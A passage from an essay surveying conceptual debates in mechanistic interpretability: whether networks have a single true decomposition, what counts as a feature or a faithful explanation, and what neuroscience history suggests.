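Some researchers think the field mainly needs clearer concepts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without having to decide which is the real unit of life. A firing nerve cell can be a single part in one explanation and a mechanism with many parts, such as ion channels, in another. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what a network does.

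They also point out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and for what that thing represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Distinguishing the two meanings removes some of the confusion about the John neuron. A model could represent both the password cracker and the apostle even if neither had its own neuron or direction.

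If researchers judge units by their usefulness, those with different purposes may never really contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want a firmer standard. They argue that a network contains its own explanation in the steps it goes through, and that a faithful account must match those steps as well as the final output. This would rule out an account that reaches the right output by the wrong steps. But it would not help us choose between the stored axes and the rotated ones. If matching means having the same numbers, the stored axes are correct by definition, and if we can convert between axes, 5 and 0 match the network as well as 3 and 4 do.

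Hu and colleagues, writing in November 2026, put more weight on rules for drawing conclusions. They want researchers to treat the choice of neuron, feature or circuit as a hypothesis. In their view, someone who finds a neuron for a concept should check whether the concept can also be read from the other neurons. Researchers should also test whether the network uses the information, because language models can encode grammatical properties that they do not need for their task. Their historical warning comes from later brain research, where the discovery of cells that respond to faces did not settle how the brain recognises a face.

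Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, draw a similar lesson from research on speech. Neuroscientists had long known which parts of the brain were involved, but they understood those parts better only after someone proposed what steps processing speech might require. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (November 2026), CarolusRenniusVitellius describes reaching the same view after setting out to explain how circuits survive training and coming to think that it was harder to say what a circuit is.

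Cammarata is more hopeful about studying networks directly. He blames weak tools and faulty network designs for much of the early confusion, and he now wants researchers to examine neurons and circuits, with AI agents running experiments on a large scale. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need several methods rather than one. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he thinks the residual stream and the attention layers will each need their own, while the MLPs are already fairly manageable.

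The retrained vision networks support Cammarata's side, because their neurons became readable without a new theory of what a feature is. The results on language models support it less clearly, because they also depended on new definitions. Under the old definition, the John neuron would still look polysemantic even with a perfect tool.

The Golgi–Cajal dispute also gives some support to both views. Thanks to Sherrington's work on the synapse, microscopists in the 1950s knew where to look and what the answer would mean, but they still needed osmium fixation, plastic embedding and glass knives to get it.
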